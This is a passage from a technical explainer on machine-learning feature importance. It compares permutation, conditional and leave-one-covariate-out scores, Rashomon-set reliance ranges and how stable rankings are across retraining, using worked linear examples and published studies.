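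The residual has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The old and new values of X1 share 0.9·X2 and differ only in their residuals, which are two independent draws. Their squared difference averages 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. The prediction changes by 2 times the difference in X1, so the squared error rises by 4 × 0.38 = 1.52. Ordinary permutation uses the full variance of 1 instead of 0.19, so its score stays at 8.

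Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes the feature, or covariate, and trains a new model on the rest. Without X1, the best prediction of the outcome replaces 2·X1 with 2 × 0.9·X2, for a total of 2.8·X2. The new model leaves out only 2 times the part of X1 that X2 can't predict. That part has variance 0.19, so the squared error rises by 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. The table gives the same calculations for other correlations.

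| Correlation | X1, permutation | X1, conditional | X1, LOCO | X2, permutation | X2, conditional | X2, LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Under squared error, the conditional score for the best possible prediction function is always twice the LOCO score, whether or not the function is linear. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves this. When the other features are fixed and the feature of interest varies, the best model without that feature predicts the average of the full model's predictions, so its extra error is the variance of those predictions. Conditional permutation compares two independent draws of the prediction, and their squared difference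 is on average twice that variance.

With fitted models, the relation between conditional permutation and LOCO scores is only approximate. Conditional permutation uses one fitted model, plus a helper model for each feature, and needs a good description of how the features relate to one another. LOCO trains a new model for each feature, so its score describes the learning algorithm and includes the randomness of retraining. Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared the two methods on bike-rental data and found similar scores, but LOCO's varied more.

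Hooker and Mentch had found the same broad agreement in their ten-feature simulation, which compared four methods: redrawing a feature conditionally, dropping it and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and redrawing it conditionally and retraining. All four ordered the features about the same way for the forest, the neural network and the linear model, and gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated.

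The choice also changed a ranking on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the forest's standard permutation measure but low when they shuffled it and retrained, probably because the data also include how warm the weather feels, which can substitute for temperature. A screening rule based on the standard measure might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which they warn could harm later analysis.

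### What a zero means

A permutation score of zero on new rows means that scrambling the feature did not change the fitted model's error. The model may ignore the feature, or it may use it in a way that neither helps nor hurts, as with the coefficient of 0.11 on an independent X3. A conditional score of zero means that the part of the feature that the other features can't predict makes no difference to the model's error. This happens when the model ignores the feature or when the other features determine it almost completely. A LOCO score of zero means that the learner predicts equally well without the feature, however much the original model relied on it.

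Researchers disagree about what a score of zero implies about the data. Ewald and colleagues linked ordinary permutation to whether a feature is associated with the outcome by itself, and concluded that it cannot show whether the feature adds anything to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that, for the best possible prediction function, ordinary permutation, conditional permutation and LOCO all give zero to exactly the same features, which are the ones that add no information once the others are known. Their result assumes that the random error is independent of the features and that no feature is an exact function of the others.

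X3, the correlated decoy, has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, so it is strongly associated with the outcome by itself. But the best prediction function is 2·X1 + X2, which doesn't use X3, so shuffling X3 doesn't change its predictions. Training has been described as a filter that removes features with nothing to add.

The proof is sound for the best function, but a fitted model only approximates that function. To extend the result, Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that as training data grow, perturbing a useless feature stops changing the model's predictions. This amounts to assuming that extrapolation does no harm in the case that matters most. Perturbing the useless feature did change the predictions of Hooker and Mentch's forest, which was trained on 200 rows.

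Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested how well trained models filter out irrelevant features. They simulated 5,000 rows with ten features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6, and trained gradient boosting models, which add up many small trees, with at least 50 seeds. Ordinary permutation gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. They report the same result for random forests, neural networks and support vector regression.

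Reyero Lobo and colleagues also cite the year in the bike-rental data, which scored zero under ordinary permutation, as a useless feature. This choice is doubtful because Hooker and Mentch's analysis of the same rental system suggested that year was worth keeping. Reyero Lobo and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they added an artificial useless feature that correlated with the real ones and got the same result.

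Stronger correlation makes filtering harder. The linear model of Ewald and colleagues relied on a useless feature and its near-copy even though it was trained on 7,000 rows. The factor of 1/(1 − ρ²) in the decoy's average score explains why that many rows were not enough.

### Reliance, impossible inputs and near-copies

If a feature adds information, all three measures give it a score above zero, but the scores differ in size. In the running example, the three scores for X1 are 8, 1.52 and 0.76, and analysts disagree about which one to call its importance.

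Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, defend what ordinary permutation importance measures. If a model predicts 2·X1 + X2, raising X1 by one unit with X2 held fixed raises the prediction by 2, however correlated the two features are. They argue that a measure of how the model uses X1 should therefore not depend on the correlation. They add that the correlation may not last. If someone later sets X1 and X2 independently, a model with a large coefficient on X1 will respond strongly to it, even if X1 was nearly redundant in the training data.

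Hooker and Mentch argue that a model's prediction for a pregnant man is not evidence of how the model uses pregnancy status for actual patients. In that example, part of the score comes from patients who cannot exist, so changing the model's predictions for them would change the score without changing its predictions for real patients.

For a linear model, the two sides hardly disagree about the facts, because the slope is the same on real rows as elsewhere. Zhu and Apley themselves regard extrapolation as a serious fault of the ordinary method for other models. The dispute matters most for forests and other flexible models, where a single score mixes the response on realistic rows with arbitrary behaviour in regions without data. That behaviour matters if such rows could occur in deployment, for example because a sensor fails or a policy changes. Otherwise, the ordinary score overstates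 how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature.

Conditional measures also have a serious fault, because they can give low scores to strongly correlated features that the model relies on. At a correlation of 0.99, X1 has a conditional score of 0.16 although its coefficient is 2. An independent feature with a coefficient of only 0.3 would score 0.18 and rank above it. An engineer who deleted every feature with a LOCO score below 0.1 would delete both X1 (0.08) and X2 (0.02), and the squared error would rise by 8.96, almost everything the model had explained. Each LOCO score measures the effect of removing that feature alone, not both together.

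Lower scores for correlated features suit someone deciding whether to pay for one more measurement, but not someone looking for every useful predictor. Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling correlated features together and then retraining the model. At a correlation of 0.9, removing X1 and X2 together raises the error by 8.6, but their separate LOCO scores add up to only 0.95.

Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed another correction, which divides the LOCO score by the variance of the feature's residual. For X1 this gives 0.76/0.19 = 4, the square of its coefficient, and for X2 it gives 0.19/0.19 = 1. The correction is unreliable when features are nearly copies of each other. At a correlation of 0.99, the residual variance is about 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies any estimation error in the LOCO score by about 50.

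### Testing for extrapolation

Conditional scores and retraining take more computation than ordinary permutation scores, so an analyst might first want to know whether the ordinary scores are trustworthy. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests. A tree bases its prediction for a row on the training rows in the same leaf, so the distance from the row to those training rows indicates how far the tree is extrapolating. TRIP adds a column of random numbers to the table before training. It then shuffles a real feature, computes each row's average distance to the training rows in its leaves, and compares this with the distance after shuffling the random column. The random column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it provides a baseline. A small p-value means that the difference in distance would be unlikely if shuffling the real feature caused no more extrapolation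 than shuffling the random column.

Foote and Krizanc tested this on ten simulated tables in which the outcome was the sum of eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. TRIP also detected the dependence between two features with zero correlation, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. For a block of three features with a correlation of only 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.33 to 0.73, and ordinary permutation scores were barely inflated.

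The test shows whether shuffling creates rows unfamiliar to the model, which would make a score suspect, but it doesn't supply a better score. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional permutation importance as the true importance, so their standard already gives less credit to features that overlap with others. When six of the eight features formed two correlated blocks, ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last and conditional permutation ranked them first. Neither ranking matches the formula for the outcome, in which all eight features contributed equally.

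TRIP also fails in wide tables. With 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features grew. This happened with every distance measure Foote and Krizanc used, because distances between points all become similar in many dimensions. They work around this by combining groups of correlated features into a few summary columns and running the test on those, so the importance scores describe the summaries rather than the original features.

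### Restricted permutations

Shuffling residuals can still produce impossible values. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 and the helper model predicts 0.95, a residual of 0.1 takes the new value to 1.05. To avoid this, Borgonovo and colleagues replace each column's values with values of the same rank from a normal distribution, predict and shuffle residuals on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps new values within the column's original range. They prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed columns are jointly normal, a form of dependence called a Gaussian copula.

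In the ten-feature test, the correct conditional score for x1 and x2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The restricted method came close to the correct score for the linear model and the neural network, and its scores varied more for the forest. The simulated features followed a Gaussian copula, exactly as the method assumes.

The Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas with 13 features each, are a better test of its practical value. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with added products of pairs of features, and it accounted for about 92% of the variation in house prices on test rows. The table shows how the model's squared-error scores changed for two features.

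| Feature | Ordinary permutation | Restricted permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of land zoned for large lots | about 220 | 0.72 |
| Crime rate | about 95 | 0.65 |

The variance of house prices is only 84, so after shuffling the zoning column the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every area. After restriction, highway access and the property tax rate became the two most important features. The change was this large because the model includes products of features, which can become enormous when a shuffle combines values that never occur together. A linear model without products extrapolates safely. SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features, also evaluates models on mixed rows, and for one home worth 8.8 thousand dollars some of those rows produced predictions around −1,000.

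The random forest's scores on the same data changed little. Its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they stay within the range of real prices. Flexible models therefore don't always do worse than linear ones here.

### Small steps instead of shuffles

Restricted permutation avoids extrapolation but keeps the discount for overlap. Zhu and Apley's measure is meant to avoid both problems. It splits a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each row, it moves the feature to the two ends of its interval and records the change in the prediction, so every altered row stays close to a real one. It then joins these small changes across the intervals into curves showing how the prediction changes over the feature's whole range. The feature's importance is the variance of those curves. In the running example, X1 scores 4 and X2 scores 1 at any correlation. These are half the ordinary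 permutation scores, so the ranking is the same.

Zhu and Apley trained neural networks on 100 simulated datasets of 200 rows, with two nearly equal features whose effects should be about the same size. The table gives the average scores, as square roots, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Most lopsided table (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-step measure | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.20, 0.38 |
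| Ordinary permutation | 0.47 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.20, 0.93 |

On average, both measures gave the two features similar importance, though on different scales. The permutation scores for any one network could be very different, which supports Hooker and Mentch's account of unstable predictions away from the data.

With 10,000 rows and four features, the network's scores became largely stable, but the forest's were still biased. The formula made x1 and x2 equally important and x3 less important, and x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.9. For a neural network, ordinary permutation scored x1, x2 and x3 at 2.31, 2.32 and 1.58, which matches the formula's ranking. For a random forest with about the same accuracy, it scored them at 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01, which put x3 ahead of x2. The small-step measure gave the forest 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24.

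The method's results depend on how it joins the small changes into curves. A simpler version that joins them in order of size exaggerated importance for the forest and the boosted trees, because their predictions are jagged. Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from similar small steps. One was far from the correct values in the ten-feature test and sensitive to the width of the intervals. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, even though x1 and x2 are correlated. That is correct if the score is meant to measure the size of each feature's coefficient, but not if it is meant to measure what each feature adds to the rest.

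Like Dorador's score, Zhu and Apley's measure uses only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show whether a feature makes them more accurate.

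## Why training again can change which features matter

Each permutation score describes one fitted model. If the analyst trains again, the new model may predict just as well while relying on different features, which changes the ranking. How much the ranking changes depends on what changed between the two training runs and on how many different models can predict about equally well from the data.

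### What can differ between two trainings

Retraining with a new seed changes only the learner's random choices. In a random forest, the seed determines which rows each tree is trained on and which features the tree can choose from at each split. If two models are trained on the same data and differ only in their seeds, any difference between their importance scores comes from the learner's randomness. Fixing the seed makes an analysis repeatable because it produces the same model each time, but the choice of that model is still arbitrary.

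New training rows represent another sample from the same population, such as another thousand patients from the same hospital. A simulation can draw a completely new table. With real data, analysts imitate a new sample by splitting the table differently, taking a random 80% of the rows, or taking a bootstrap sample, which draws as many rows as the table has, with replacement. These imitated samples overlap, so models trained on them usually differ less than models trained on separate samples would. Two random 80% subsamples, for example, share about 80% of their rows.

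A new noise draw, possible only in a simulation, represents the same patients with outcomes that differ by chance. The rows used for scoring often change too, unintentionally, because a new split of the table changes the test rows along with the training rows, so scores can change even if the model barely does.

With 50 rows and random errors of variance 1, each least-squares coefficient in the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across noise draws. The expected score on new rows is 4 times the fitted coefficient for X1, and 2 times the fitted coefficient for X2. X1's score therefore averages 8 with a standard deviation of about 0.57, and X2's averages 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so X1 practically always ranks first.

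If we add a column X4 that has a correlation of 0.99 with X1 but does not enter the formula, the coefficients of X1 and X4 each vary with a standard deviation of about 1. In roughly one noise draw in six, X4 gets the larger coefficient and the higher score. The sum of the two coefficients still has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, and predictions on new rows are about as accurate as they would be with four independent features, so the analyst can't tell from the model's accuracy that the ranking is fragile.

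### An exact copy

If the correlation is raised to 1, X4 = X1 in every row. All models whose coefficients on X1 and X4 add up to 2, and whose coefficient on X2 is 1, then make the same predictions on every real row. The table gives the permutation scores of four such models. The last column gives the score when X1 and X4 are shuffled together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row.

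| Fitted model | X1 | X4 | X2 | X1 and X4 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 + X2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| X1 + X4 + X2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2·X4 + X2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3·X1 − X4 + X2 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Every score in the table is correct about its own model. The model 2·X4 + X2 ignores X1, so its score of 0 for X1 is right. But no score for X1 alone shows whether X1 matters in the data. The formula for the outcome contains X1 and not X4, but the two features have identical values, so no amount of data could show which of them belongs in the formula. Only the table's last column is the same for all four models, because it treats X1 and X4 as one source of information.

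When X1 and X4 are identical, the way a model divides weight between them often depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, so it divides a total weight of 2 evenly, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The lasso gives the same penalty to every split in which neither coefficient is negative, so the result may depend on the order of the columns. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each coefficient in the direction that reduces the error. In a linear model, it always changes the coefficients of X1 and X4 by the same amount, so any difference between their starting values remains after training. If the seed starts them at 0.3 and −0.1, they finish at 1.2 and 0.8, and X1 has a permutation importance of 2.88, compared with 1.28 for X4. Another seed could reverse the order.

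Conditional permutation importance and LOCO do give the same values for all four models, 0 for both X1 and X4. But as with near-copies, deleting both columns would remove the strongest predictor in the table.

Every way of ranking X1 and X4 has a flaw. A ranking that always puts X1 above X4 is wrong about the model 2·X4 + X2. A ranking that follows each model reverses from one training to the next, and one that declares a tie doesn't order the two features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states the general result that no feature ranking is faithful, stable and complete under collinearity, when one feature is nearly a linear function of others.

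### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

Exact copies are rare in practice, but many models often predict almost equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set using a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, all chosen by the analyst. The set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance (MCR) is the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among the models in that set.

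We can compute the range exactly for linear models in the running example. Suppose the random error has variance 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, which is 10% of the best model's loss. The table gives the lowest and highest expected permutation scores, as differences in squared error, with and without correlation between X1 and X2.

| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Range for X1 | Range for X2 |
|---|---|---|
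| 0 | 6.74 to 9.26 | 1.37 to 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 3.53 to 14.27 | 0.21 to 5.59 |

The best model gives X1 a score of 8 and X2 a score of 2 in both rows. When the features are independent, every model in the set ranks X1 above X2. At a correlation of 0.9, the set also includes the model 1.29·X1 + 1.71·X2, which gives X1 a score of 3.53 and X2 a score of 5.59. An analyst who happened to get that model would name X2 as the more important feature, even though the model's squared error is only 10% higher than the best model's.

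The range of reliance depends heavily on the class of models considered. If X4 is an exact copy of X1, the model 12·X1 − 10·X4 + X2 makes the same predictions as 2·X1 + X2. Larger coefficients can cancel in the same way, so if the coefficients have no limit, reliance on X1 has no upper bound. Fisher and colleagues also define a version of the range based on conditional importance, which is generally closer to no reliance.

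Their COMPAS study used the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as the outcome. They fitted the reference model on 500 defendants and measured reliance on the other 2,873, with a tolerance of 10% of the cross-validated loss. They shuffled race and sex as one group and, separately, age, number of prior offences and an indicator for a felony charge as another. The table gives reliance as a ratio, where 1 means no reliance.

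| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over the Rashomon set | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The upper figure of 1.56 means that shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%. The reference model's 1.09 applies only to that model, so it cannot give such a bound. The two ranges do not overlap, although the bootstrap intervals do slightly. When Fisher and colleagues retrained without race and sex, the held-out loss fell to 0.94 times its previous value, so the learner did not need them.

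These figures are limited by the class of models. A penalty keeps the models from becoming more extreme, so 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, however well or badly it predicts. COMPAS itself could rely on age and criminal history more heavily than that. The two groups of features also aren't fully separate. Prior convictions for minor offences can stand in for race where the police arrest some racial groups more often than others, and any such effect counts here as reliance on criminal history.

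### Trade-offs between features

A separate range for each feature can mislead, because the highest scores may come from different models. In the table above, X1 can score 14.27 and X2 can score 5.59, but the model that gives X1 14.27 gives X2 only 0.21. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) therefore keeps each model's scores together, representing each model in the Rashomon set as a point with one coordinate per feature. These points form the variable importance cloud. For linear models, the cloud is an ellipsoid when the features are independent, and correlation between features distorts that shape.

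They applied this to 7,214 defendants from Broward County, predicting whether each person reoffended within two years. The six features were all yes/no: age under 20, race, gender, prior offences, juvenile offences and the current charge. Some good logistic models did not rely on race at all. Among those that relied on race most, with a ratio near 1.05, the ratio for prior offences was between about 1.025 and 1.075. Where the ratio for prior offences was near its maximum of 1.13, models relied less on race. Models that relied less on criminal history had to rely more on race to keep the same accuracy, but age showed no such trade-off. Small decision trees showed the same trade-off between race and criminal history, but they ranked gender above age, while logistic models ranked age above gender.

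These ratios are all close to 1, so no single feature in the data was indispensable. Dong and Rudin could draw firmer conclusions from another dataset, which they used to predict whether people would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Across the good models, the ratio was 1.19 to 1.31 for never drinking coffee and 1.06 to 1.16 for having no urgent place to go. Every good model therefore relied on coffee drinking more than any good model relied on urgency. The ratio for sunny weather was 1.00 in every good model. Dong and Rudin then looked for the good model that relied least on urgency, which they thought the survey measured badly. That model's ratio for urgency was 1.06, against 1.10 for the ordinary logistic model, and its loss was about 3% higher.

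*CASHomon Sets* (2026) widens the set of models by collecting near-optimal ones from several classes and settings. It compares their permutation scores, averaged over ten shuffles and rescaled to make the classes comparable. For the feature "priors..0", most models in an ordinary Rashomon set scored near zero or near one, whereas most scores in the wider collection fell between 0.25 and 0.6. An analyst who looked at only one class would have judged the feature either irrelevant or dominant, depending on the model.

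Other methods use exact search to list good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by a leave-one-feature-out score and compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees. On the "bank" dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22, so features that the best tree ranked higher tended to rank slightly lower across the 10,000 trees. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation to 0.64. On the "banknote" dataset, the correlations were 0.68 for the best tree and 0.93 for the best 100, so the best tree alone was a fair guide.

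*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) keeps the best 1,000 logistic models that each use ten features, from a simulated table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 features. It reports the share of these models that contain each feature, and the lowest and highest reliance on it. That share resembles a selection rate, but all the models come from one table, so a high share does not show that the feature would be selected again in a new sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows more generally that importance scores computed over a Rashomon set are themselves unstable. A Rashomon set also contains only models built from the recorded columns. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) covers the case where an unrecorded variable affects the outcome.

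The Rashomon set includes models that no ordinary learner would return, such as 12·X1 − 10·X4 + X2, so MCR shows what is possible but not much about what is typical. Retraining shows what one learner typically does, but it can miss most of the set. For example, ridge regression on the table with the exact copy would split the weight evenly whatever the seed, so the scores for X1 would look stable even though a model that ignores X1 predicts just as well.

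### Seeds against samples

Most measurements of how much scores change after retraining, and how much of that change comes from the seed alone, use scores other than permutation importance. Their figures do not transfer directly, but they do show which conditions make rankings unstable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the data split for SHAP scores. When 50 models shared the same training rows and test set but had different seeds, the order of 102 pairs of features (23%) was unstable. For the worst pair, the order was about as predictable as a coin toss. When each seed also had its own split of the data, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable, so the seed alone accounted for most of the unstable pairs. The paper attributes the increase to the changing test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows, and the comparison cannot separate the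 two effects.

*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) makes a similar comparison for random forests. Its method builds a set of features one at a time, scoring every remaining candidate at each step by how much adding it improves the forest's predictions on out-of-bag rows. Across six datasets and four set sizes, Oh froze the search and rescored all the candidates 20 times, either with new seeds or on new 80% subsamples of the training data. The table gives the average rank correlation between two rescorings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

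| Score for a candidate feature | New seeds | New 80% subsamples |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag accuracy | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Average change in the probability of the true class | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The same average, counting only the increases | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Changing the seed disturbed the order about as much as changing the rows. One reason is that a forest trained on a new subsample also draws new rows for each tree, so the right-hand column includes the forest's own randomness as well as the effect of new data. The forests were also small, with 40 shallow trees, so each row was out of bag for only about 15 of them. Oh measured how similar the chosen feature sets were from one training fold to the next, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Going from 40 to 160 trees raised this similarity by 0.105 and hardly changed accuracy. A user who sees unstable forest scores can therefore make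 them somewhat more stable by using more trees.

Over 26 datasets, feature sets chosen by permutation importance scored 0.518 on the same scale, and those chosen by impurity importance scored 0.853. Classifiers trained on the two kinds of set performed almost equally well, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.8619 and 0.8620. Stability alone is not a reason to prefer impurity importance, however, because that measure's bias towards features with many distinct values is also repeatable.

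### Many features and few rows

Rankings are least stable when a table has far more features than its rows can support. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which were signals. Each row belonged to one of two classes. The average of each signal differed between the classes, by 3.0 for the strongest signal, x1, falling to 0.8 for x10. The random spread within each class had a standard deviation of 3, and 30% of the values were zero. They trained XGBoost models and measured importance with SHAP.

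In a single run with one train–test split, x1 scored 0.00 and ranked 669th. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the training on 1,000 bootstrap samples and ranked features by a score that rewards large and consistent SHAP values, x1 came first. Its SHAP total was never zero, while the weak signal x9 had a total of zero in 37% of the runs and ranked 85th. With ten bootstrap runs, x1 to x4 still took the top four places, but x8 ranked 317th, compared with 53rd after 1,000 runs.

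x1's rank of 669 looks worse than it is. The signals x7, x8, x1 and x9 all scored 0.00 and ranked 333rd, 387th, 669th and 670th, so most of the distance between them is probably tie-breaking among features the model barely used. However, XGBoost's own gain score, which is zero for a feature that no tree splits on, ranked x1 fifth, so the two scores probably come from different fits. If so, the example is stronger evidence of what retraining changes, but weaker evidence of how often such changes happen.

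The highest-ranked features can change even when every model is accurate. Xiang and colleagues also trained models to classify cancers in the Golub gene data, a well-known set with far more genes than patients. Classification was perfect on three different train–test splits, but the three highest-ranked genes differed between them. A laboratory using these rankings to choose genes for follow-up experiments would have chosen differently after each split.

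*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes an even smaller dataset, of coral under heat stress. It measured importance by gradient saliency, which is how strongly a neural network's output responds to small changes in an input. Across seeds, with the training rows fixed, the similarity between the selected feature sets was 0.00 to 0.06, no better than picking features at random. A t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, selected identical sets every time because it makes no random choices for the seed to affect. With only 13 samples, its selections could still be accidents of those samples.

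The problem also appeared in neural networks trained on large datasets. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained networks five times from random starting weights on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured importance with gradients, with DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network relative to a reference input, and with LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. Scores from different runs were poorly correlated under all three measures. Averaging each run's scores over its training epochs improved the correlation considerably on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

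Gyawali and colleagues also found that weaker features and features correlated with others had less stable scores. The result for correlated features fits the near-copies explanation, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The result for weak features is partly arithmetic, because they measured a feature's strength by its average importance over the five runs and its instability by the standard deviation divided by that average. A small average by itself therefore makes the instability large.

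Rankings can also be stable. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, predicted goal difference from 17 match statistics, such as shots on target and successful passes, using about 5,400 matches from five European leagues. They repeated every experiment with five seeds. The order of importance was stable for these matches, and it was consistent across leagues, between a random forest and a neural network, and between SHAP and a second importance measure. With thousands of rows and only 17 features, there was little room for equally good models that relied on different features. When they applied the same models to 17 university matches, the explanations became less stable. They had not retrained the models, so this extra instability came from the rows used for scoring.

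The importance measure can also cause part of the variation. LIME, for example, draws random inputs around each row, so its scores can change even when the model does not. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) trained five random forests with different seeds on each dataset and counted how many different features reached the top places for each row across the five. Their measure, which uses the splits inside the trees, ranked features more consistently than LIME and SHAP did on the same forests.

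### What repeated seeds can settle

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025) studied random forests and their built-in importance score in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*. On breast cancer data with one 80/20 train/test split, cell size ranked first under both seed 42 and seed 43, but the next four places differed considerably. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each row once, bare nuclei ranked first instead. On data from 48 people, 14 of them with Alzheimer's disease, they kept the seed fixed and changed only the validation scheme, and the two top-five lists shared only one feature.

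Accuracy on a diabetes dataset also changed, from 91.42% with seed 42 to 97.14% with seed 43. The test set was 20% of 351 rows, or about 70, so the difference is four patients. Changes like this are unsurprising with a small test set, which affects importance scores in the same way.

To address this, they train up to 400 forests per person with different seeds, each time leaving that person out of the training data. They record the most important features whenever the forest classifies the person correctly, then combine the records into one ranking. The ranking settled after 256 trials on the breast cancer data and 400 on the diabetes data.

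The settled ranking does not depend on the luck of any one seed, but it still comes from almost the same data. Every trial for a given person uses the same training rows, and the rows for two different people differ by only one person each, so the ranking describes what the learner does with this table. If the table contains an accidental pattern, all 400 forests will find it, and their agreement will not show whether another hospital's patients share it. Averaging over enough trials also makes any score stable, whether or not the score is correct. Vos and colleagues checked the Alzheimer's ranking against significance tests from an earlier paper and found that four of their top five features were also significant there. The earlier paper used the same dataset, so the agreement does not show that the ranking would hold for new patients.

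Training a model many times can help separate features that usually rank high from those that do so only occasionally, which a single run cannot do. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) ranked 351 biological molecules by SHAP scores over many training runs. Even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes dropped to the middle of the list. Others ranked high in a few runs and very low in most, and the paper suggests treating these as less important.

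### Patterns the model never learned

A score near zero can also mean that training failed to find a real pattern. The model then does not use the feature's information at all, and its error is higher than it needs to be. In the exact-copy example, by contrast, the model 2·X4 + X2 still uses the information in X1 through X4.

To see how easily this goes unnoticed, add two more features to the running example. Let A and B each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and let the outcome be

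Y = 2·X1 + X2 + A·B + random error of variance 1.

The product A·B averages zero at every value of A and at every value of B, so neither column helps a linear model predict the outcome. The linear model learns 2·X1 + X2, which accounts for 71% of the variation in the outcome, and gives A and B permutation scores of 0. A model that learned the product would account for 86% and give A and B a score of 2 each, the same as X2. With real data, nobody would know that 86% was attainable, and 71% would look respectable. Checking a model's accuracy before reading its scores therefore catches a model that has learned nothing, but can miss one that has learned most of the pattern.

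Flexible learners can also miss the product of A and B. A decision tree chooses each split by how much it immediately reduces impurity, and a first split on A or B alone barely reduces it. Oh's method, which adds features one at a time, did not reliably find such pairs in simulations with a known answer. A forest may split on A by luck and then make a useful split on B, so retraining with other seeds could give A and B positive scores in some runs. The linear model will give them zero in every run, and that consistency would be misleading.

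Shuffling related columns together helps distinguish the two kinds of zero. With the exact copy, shuffling X1 and X4 together gives an importance of 8 even for a model that ignores X1. With the missed product, shuffling A and B together still gives 0, because the model uses neither. To find the missing pattern, the analyst has to train a different kind of model and see whether the error falls.

Rashomon sets share this limitation when no model in the class can express the pattern. Fisher and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended partly on the squares of two features, then analysed it using only linear models. They built 95% intervals for how much the true function relies on each feature in two ways. One method retrained the linear model on 500 bootstrap samples and used the spread of its reliance values. The other used the range of reliance values across the Rashomon set, plus a bootstrap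 margin, and its intervals were typically two to four times wider. With moderate curvature, the retraining intervals missed the true value too often, while the wider ones still covered it. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

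## Selection rates over repeated trials

If retraining can change which features rank highest, an analyst can retrain many times and count. A feature's selection rate is the share of trials in which the selection rule picks it. For feature j and T trials,

selection rate of j = (number of trials in which the rule picks j) / T.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose what each trial will redraw: the seed, the rows or, in a simulation, the random errors.
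2. Redraw it and train a new model.
3. Score every feature, for example by permutation importance on held-out rows.
4. Apply the selection rule to the scores and record the chosen set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T sets, then count how many contain each feature.

### The number of trials and the rule

With a limited number of trials, the rate is only an estimate. If the trials are independent and the rate is r, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

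√(r·(1 − r)/T).

A feature that the rule picks in 12 of 20 trials has a rate of 0.6 and a standard error of √(0.24/20) ≈ 0.11, so 20 trials aren't enough to distinguish it from a feature with a rate of 0.7. A hundred trials reduce the standard error to 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400. If the rule picks a feature in every trial or in none, the formula gives a standard error of 0, even though a feature whose true rate is 0.86 has about a 5% chance of being picked in all 20.

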